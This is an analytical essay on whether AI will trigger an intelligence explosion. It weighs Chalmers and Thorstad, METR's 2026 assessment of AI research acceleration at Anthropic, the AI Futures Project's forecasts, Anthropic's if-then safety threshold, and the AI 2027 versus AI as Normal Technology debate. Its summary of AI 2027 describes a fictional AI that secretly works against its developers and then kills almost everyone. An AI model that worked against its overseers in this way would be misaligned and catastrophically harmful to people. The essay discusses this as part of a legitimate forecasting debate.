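The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting system. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

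He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, an idea Pinker rejects. It only needs some ability, such as programming, that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability and that tends to increase along with other abilities people care about. This version can fail in another way, if AI keeps getting better at programming without getting much better at diplomacy or medicine.

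### Thorstad on growth

Chalmers supported proportionality by observing that Alan Turing's abilities as a designer differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Returns can be high at such a moment, but Chalmers needs them to stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

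Thorstad's main objection is to the kind of growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Many models of an explosion are hyperbolic, meaning that growth speeds up so much that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Hyperbolic growth has misled people before, as when a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population to infinity in 2026.

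Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't help, because the problems themselves get harder. Energy, capital and the size of atoms also limit hardware improvements. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

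Thorstad states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the working paper (Thorstad 2022), he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", while in the abstract of the published paper he calls them "undersupported". An undersupported assumption might still be true, so the published abstract is more a criticism of other people's arguments than a forecast. In the text of the published paper, he makes the stronger claim that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

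One of his arguments depends on the choice of scale. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, among other things. But every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in points is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had conceded that if his own argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. To find out whether AI research will accelerate itself, we need a scale that measures how much research an AI can do.

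### A simple model of returns

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and AI that is twice as capable does the research twice as fast. Let r be the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Each doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the AI doing the research is also twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

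| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

When r is above 1, growth accelerates. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, though physical limits would stop the process first. When r is below 1, capability keeps rising but its growth rate falls. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last.

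In this model, growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. At r = 2, for example, each doubling requires 41% more research than the last. In one of Thorstad's own examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, so the industry needed about eighteen times the effort to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. Effort therefore doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which puts r at around 5. That is far above the threshold, but it measures progress in transistor counts, not in a machine's ability to do research. If 33 million times as many transistors improve that ability only modestly, the loop may still be too weak for growth to accelerate. Thorstad's point about transistors and intelligence is therefore a much stronger objection than his point that ideas get harder to find.

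The threshold of 1 also depends on the assumption that faster research requires only more capable AI, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on labor and computing power, so that doubling only the labor raises effort by a factor of 1.41. With a fixed stock of chips, growth then accelerates only if r is above 2, and the top row of the table becomes the borderline case.

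### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until 2026, nobody outside the AI companies had much evidence about how strong this loop is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is based on work METR staff did at the company over eleven weeks. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

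Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The published measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

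METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This figure bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, and it is also the least certain. Progress can also speed up because people have a good idea. For example, in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause.

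Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for AI building better AI.)

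Mowshowitz also explains why the unreleased models matter. Someone who looks only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model came out, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump would be of little use in predicting next year's progress. He says this explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included, and that the rate of progress has increased.

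### How much AI must be helping

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report.)

Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labor and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in the model above, so labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9. Because ideas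 also run out sooner when research goes faster, she arrives at perhaps 10 today. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

She compares this to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. That is a lot of help, but if both figures are right, making researchers 12 times as fast has only doubled the pace, which shows how much else limits progress. Staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them. If so, each bit of extra labor achieves more than these figures imply.

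### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Results from other companies are mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited more compute and investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

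Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models or using looser language than the October report, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to improve at a constant rate, and AI could supply the extra effort without speeding up progress. An intelligence explosion requires more than a large contribution from AI or a speedup in progress.

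### A superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The project defines this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Until then, Kokotajlo, who had expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

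They read METR's results as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That matches the published index, since 80% of a 0.9-fold gain is about 0.7. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would give a speed-up of only 1.3. A 1.7-fold speed-up would put the real world five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, which the next section covers.

The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is an if-then claim. The second half of the post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition. The omission matters because the same post urges companies to pause or slow down. Suppose a reader thinks a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The reader's overall forecast should be 45%, which is too low to call "likely".

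### When a surprised model can supply the new date

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier than before and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. After METR's figures came out, the three forecasters used the same model to work out what the figures implied. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

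This is fine in principle, because unlikely things happen and a good model should be usable for predicting what follows them. For example, a person who thinks a die is probably fair, but might be loaded, should use those same beliefs to predict the next roll after seeing ten sixes.

Filtering is sound if the new figure is close to the truth. But it treats 1.7 as a fact, and METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its analysis choices. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and then sees a measurement that is eight times as likely if the speed-up really is that large. The forecaster should raise the 4% to 25%, whereas filtering raises it to 100%. METR had better evidence than the published index, so the right figure may be much higher than 25%, but outsiders have to trust METR on that.

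The model's explanation of the surprise also has to be correct. Suppose someone was 90% sure of a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and thought the result had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the result, they should be only about 55% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for why their model had been wrong but couldn't come to strong conclusions, which weakens the case for the February date. In the surviving simulations, progress is fast for whatever reasons the model allows. If the real reason was something else, such as a burst of extra experiments, those simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next.

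A good way to check the surviving simulations is to test their other predictions. In the median one, for example, AI in September 2026 was about as good as a median researcher at judging which research is worth doing. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". When Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, that AI was already speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

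Besides the filtered model, the forecast used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They make "probably 2027" easier to defend than February, but they aren't independent of one another, because most start from the same few months of data, much of it from Anthropic.

### From delegating tasks to an explosion

In a Substack note in September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan denied that each step from delegating tasks to AI to an intelligence explosion follows from the one before. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that a step won't happen. But if he is right, evidence for an early step doesn't automatically support a later one, and the evidence from 2026 is much better for the early steps.

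Having AI write most of a lab's code isn't enough by itself to speed up the lab's progress. METR's results suggest that Anthropic did make faster progress once AI wrote most of its code, but Google DeepMind's October report describes a lab where AI wrote most of the code and progress didn't speed up.

The returns model applies to the step from full automation to accelerating progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two lessons people drew from the assessment. He thinks it clearly shows that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but it only moderately changed his view on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, which raises total research effort, which makes AI more capable. The 2026 evidence made him much more confident about the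 supply of labor. It also counts against the view of economists who thought a fixed supply of compute would stop extra labor from making much difference, since progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always thought was the more plausible version of the worry. He concludes that the evidence "could go either way".

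Davidson adds that the stages constrain one another. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labor still has to explain why progress sped up. The most likely alternative is that a given amount of effort brings more progress than people thought, which would also strengthen the loop.

Ramez Naam (2026) made the skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates from the available data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model above, that would mean an r of 0.1 to 0.2, and each doubling would take at least 16 times as long as the one before. He argues that labs need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

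Later evidence has weakened part of that case. Naam wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, though he said that he could be wrong and that the field needed better data. METR then reported a lab moving twice as fast. His estimate of the loop's strength is harder to refute, because a lab can double its pace once even if the loop then fades. Settling whether his estimate is right will take several more years of data, or a closer look at how much progress each increase in research effort has produced.

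The last step is from superhuman AI research to superintelligence in general. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, points out that they provide no evidence about this step. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often agree that AI will automate AI research, but they think it will then get stuck for lack of data from other fields and on tasks where success is hard to define. Chalmers raised the same worry about programming and diplomacy, and METR's assessment covers only well-specified tasks.

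Whether an intelligence explosion happens may matter less than the debate about it suggests. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doesn't think people could handle that pace either.

### A safety rule that a forecast set off

Some AI companies have built if-then claims into their safety policies. In an *if-then commitment*, a company says in advance that if its AI reaches a certain threshold, it will take specified precautions. Such a commitment lets people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree now on what to do if it does.

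Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. For the threshold to be met in the July 2026 version, as Cotra describes it, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

It was a close call whether anyone had *observed* this. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report was less definite, giving a central estimate just under 2 and adding that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*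 (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

The estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be above or below 2. Whether it had reached 2 also depends on what is being measured. The total pace may have reached 2, but the part due to AI, at about 1.7, had not. The result of a rule based only on observation would have depended on small choices in the analysis, made by a company with a great deal of money at stake.

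On November 10, in an amended version of its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. A forecast satisfied the condition of this if-then rule, because Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Acting on a forecast has an advantage, since a company that waits to observe a dangerous speed-up may have little time left to respond. But the rule then works only as well as the forecast. Anthropic makes the forecast and also decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see. And "expect" could mean a 51% chance within three months or a 20% chance within two years. To let others check such a rule, a company could write the probability and the date into the condition and have an outside group such as METR make the estimate.

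## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely discussed accounts of an intelligence explosion. It is a story, with dates, about a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. By early 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the model. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has superintelligence. Staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, which is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

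The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, twelve days later, in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products, and people then have to learn to use the products and reorganize their work around them.

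### What kind of claim each essay makes

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called their scenario a "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. It was also Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication his median was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031.

The year a forecaster considers most likely for AGI can still have a low probability. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 14% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029, 7% in 2030, and less in every later year. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2030, but she thinks there is a 76% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

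The details of the story are even less likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario, Lifland says that the team tried to get the big points right and then filled in specifics that they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also couldn't write down the most likely event at each step, because that would leave out unlikely events altogether. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027. Lifland thinks the story should probably have had more such events.

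The happier ending describes how things might go well, if they do. The team thought the race ending was more likely. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the statement "AI is normal technology" a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. They predict the median outcome and give no probabilities. The prescription makes the prediction harder to test. In a guide published that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits to AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. If governments removed those limits and people then lost control of AI, critics would say that the prediction had failed, and Narayanan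 and Kapoor could say that governments had not taken their advice.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the AI as Normal Technology framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. This condition makes the framework's prediction an if-then claim too. A forecast would also have to give the probability that no such discontinuity occurs.

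### How Pinker read the scenario

Pinker's November 2026 essay answering Alexander begins with the biological weapons. Pinker calls the scenario a forecast of doomsday and "not just a thought experiment". He notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. He adds that Alexander gave no dates, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", and their median estimates were somewhat later.

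The authors' note he quotes is about when somebody will build AGI. In the scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030, as the passage at the top of his essay makes clear. A hurried reader will conclude that Alexander expects everyone to die in 2027, and may count the theory as refuted when that doesn't happen. Six weeks is also the time until 2027 begins, not until it ends, so AGI could have arrived as late as thirteen months after he wrote and still matched the scenario's year.

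Pinker is right to treat the scenario as more than a thought experiment, since its authors put a year in the title and said they were trying to predict accurately. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with newer medians or model outputs, and for reporting that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. His median did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 adds about a year to the change.

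### Scoring a scenario

A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) therefore compares the pace of real-world progress with the pace in the scenario. A score of 100% means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 50% means it is half as fast.

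| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In February 2026 the AI 2027 team estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary analysis in July, with more data, gave 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On METR's time horizons the pace was either 104% or 66%, depending on whether one uses the curve published with the scenario, which contained an error, or a corrected one. The team was grading its own predictions, though it published the spreadsheet.

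In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If the pace stayed constant at 65% of the predicted rate, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029; at 75%, it would be between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall as growth in compute and staff slowed, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, they estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The world had fallen behind the scenario on many measures but was apparently ahead on AI's speedup of research, which drives the scenario's events.

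We can't tell from the grade which essay is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly. They point out that an earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. We also can't tell from how fast benchmark scores or revenue rise whether AI will develop goals of its own, which is what makes the race ending a disaster.

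Narayanan and Kapoor made a few testable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions. This result is close to contradicting the prediction, but it compares AI with individuals rather than teams, and "equal or beat" is slightly weaker than "meaningfully outperform". Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that advances in AI can improve the human forecasters' performance. If the human team may use the best AI forecaster, the prediction could hardly fail, because the team can always copy that forecaster's answers.

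### The two if-then claims both sides accept

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised when it didn't find any. Carlini then brought the two camps together to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for the AI 2027 side, and Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI as Normal Technology side.

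*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on two if-then claims. The first is that if nobody has *strong AGI* yet, AI will be a normal technology. The second is that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things won't be normal at all. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning, adapting to new situations and working without supervision.

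The same mechanism supports both claims. When AI takes over one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and whatever AI still can't do limits how fast the whole job gets done. Strong AGI would be at least as good as people at moving to new tasks, so people would no longer have anywhere to move to. The definition of strong AGI includes this ability, which makes the second claim close to true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor concede little by accepting it, since they say that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

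A footnote qualifies the first claim with AI 2027's view that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if there is a long gap between AI that matches top humans at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all jobs.

### Where the disagreement went

The two sides disagree sharply about how likely the condition is. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

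These dates reflect a disagreement about what limits progress. Alexander and his co-authors think the main limit is AI's own ability, which AI can raise by doing AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limit is the time it takes to gather experience, prove that something is safe and change institutions. They deny that better technical design could overcome such limits, so they don't regard self-improving AI as a crux, and their first essay barely discussed it. But they concede in a footnote to their guide to AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. Self-improvement is therefore at least partly a crux, since finding out whether it happens would change their minds somewhat.

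*AI as Normal Technology* uses self-driving cars as one of its main examples. Each improvement let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but safety limited how quickly anyone could expand the tests, and the process took more than two decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data today's AI needs, and future AI may need less. This is a good answer about learning but a weaker one about permission to drive, because regulators know roughly what to expect from a teenager and would still want road tests of a new kind of driver, however fast it had learned.

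The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But slow adoption by doctors wouldn't stop the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project says its argument depends mainly on early adoption by the AI companies themselves, the government and the military.

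The two sides also disagree about what the condition means. Narayanan and Kapoor think that any notion of AGI describes a system together with its environment, and that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. AI 2027 holds that a company could have strong AGI running on its own computers before almost anyone else had used it.

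Suppose that in 2029 a company has a model that could do any job as well as the best person, given the same training and access. It has not yet worked in a hospital, a court or a factory, and it isn't allowed to in most of them. AI 2027 would count this model as strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that strong AGI won't exist until the model has learned to do those jobs in the places where people do them. On that reading, the condition is met only after most of the external obstacles have gone, and it is then unsurprising that life isn't normal. Both camps have signed the same sentence, but it would commit them to different things in 2029.

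### The shared forecasts in December 2026

In the joint statement, all five authors also forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 side agreed "only barely". About a year later, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) describes a chart of the AI 2027 authors' latest dates for AI that beats top human experts, which all fall between September 2027 and September 2028. This kind of AI is nearly the same as strong AGI, so the AI 2027 side has abandoned the shared forecast. Events haven't refuted the forecast, since strong AGI hasn't arrived. Narayanan also argued in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

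They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The evidence against this forecast is stronger. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes him as believing that he had discovered it "working with Claude". On a strict reading, a proof found in partnership isn't independent. But the same page reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal prompting, identified the creator of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes and found a new archival source. That work was independent, but it was history rather than science. The OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a better example of independent scientific discovery, if mathematics counts as science.

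Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues present evidence on the other side in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results suggest that AI can make discoveries when a proof or a document settles whether they are right, but struggles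 when somebody has to judge which question is worth pursuing.

The forecast about discovery has failed if mathematics counts and a person may choose the problem. It could still come true if "independently" means that the AI also decides what to investigate, as a scientist does. The forecast doesn't specify which meaning is intended.

The forecast about benchmarks has done best. The authors thought that AI might match or exceed expert humans by 2027 or 2028 on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. In April 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, reported that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted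 to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The difference matters because the authors had in mind a single system that nobody needs to tune for each test. For the most part, though, they only called this outcome possible, so lower scores would not have proved them wrong.

Neither side expected good scores to make AI dependable. In a joint statement, they wrote that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It made only two errors, but a person had to fix one of them. That result is impressive, and it roughly matches the statement's prediction that AI would usually succeed but sometimes need help.

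### Whether the if-then claims hold up

The second claim, that strong AGI within a decade wouldn't be normal, hasn't been tested, because nobody has built strong AGI. The first is harder to judge. In explaining what "normal" meant, the authors wrote that automating parts of AI research would accelerate progress, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy, however, describes a doubling of the pace as "dramatically accelerated progress", and METR found roughly a doubling at Anthropic. Cotra also uses "dramatically" in the title of her post. If a doubling does count as dramatic, AI has stopped being normal in one respect before strong AGI.

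In its defense, AI 2027 has a footnote that allows for an early transition. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that they always said AI's effects come from its use by the rest of society. In September, Narayanan observed that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and that it remains unclear whether their users are much better off. On this reading, a doubling at one company is compatible with a normal economy. I think the claim holds for the economy but fails, or nearly fails, for AI research.

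### Agreeing on policy

Half of the joint statement is about policy. All the authors want AI companies to report on their safety measures, outside auditors to test models, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They think that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

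People with very different forecasts can agree on a policy if it is worthwhile under each of their forecasts. Suppose a reporting rule does 1 unit of harm and 2 units of ordinary good, such as exposing faulty products, plus another 50 units of good if there is an intelligence explosion. The rule is worthwhile whatever the chance of an explosion. Now suppose a pause in AI development does 100 units of harm, and does 1,000 units of good if there would otherwise be an explosion. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of an explosion is above 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% will agree about the rule and disagree about the pause.

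An if-then claim can support a policy in the same way. Both sides accept that *if* AI improved very quickly in secret, the result could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would improve that fast, but watching for it takes little effort, and they think openness about AI is useful anyway.

The two sides agree less about policies that depend on the forecast. AI 2027 argues that it is extremely important to solve alignment before strong AGI, because other means of control would probably fail against superhuman systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI without aligning it isn't particularly hard. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international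 agreement.

Even so, the two sides have moved closer on one point. Narayanan wrote in September that people who understand and check the work are a valuable bottleneck, and that AI research with no people involved would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. The AI 2027 team wants to stop the same kind of research, though Narayanan doesn't share their reasons for thinking it is close.

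Transparency has been difficult in practice. The joint statement calls for information about AI's latest abilities to reach the public quickly. When METR assessed Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence was removed, but they can't see it. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that even the easy policies would be a huge challenge, and that more radical ones had little hope without them.

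### Whether there is a middle ground

Many people have looked for a position between the two essays. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard, because each essay expresses a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. Combining parts of both may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

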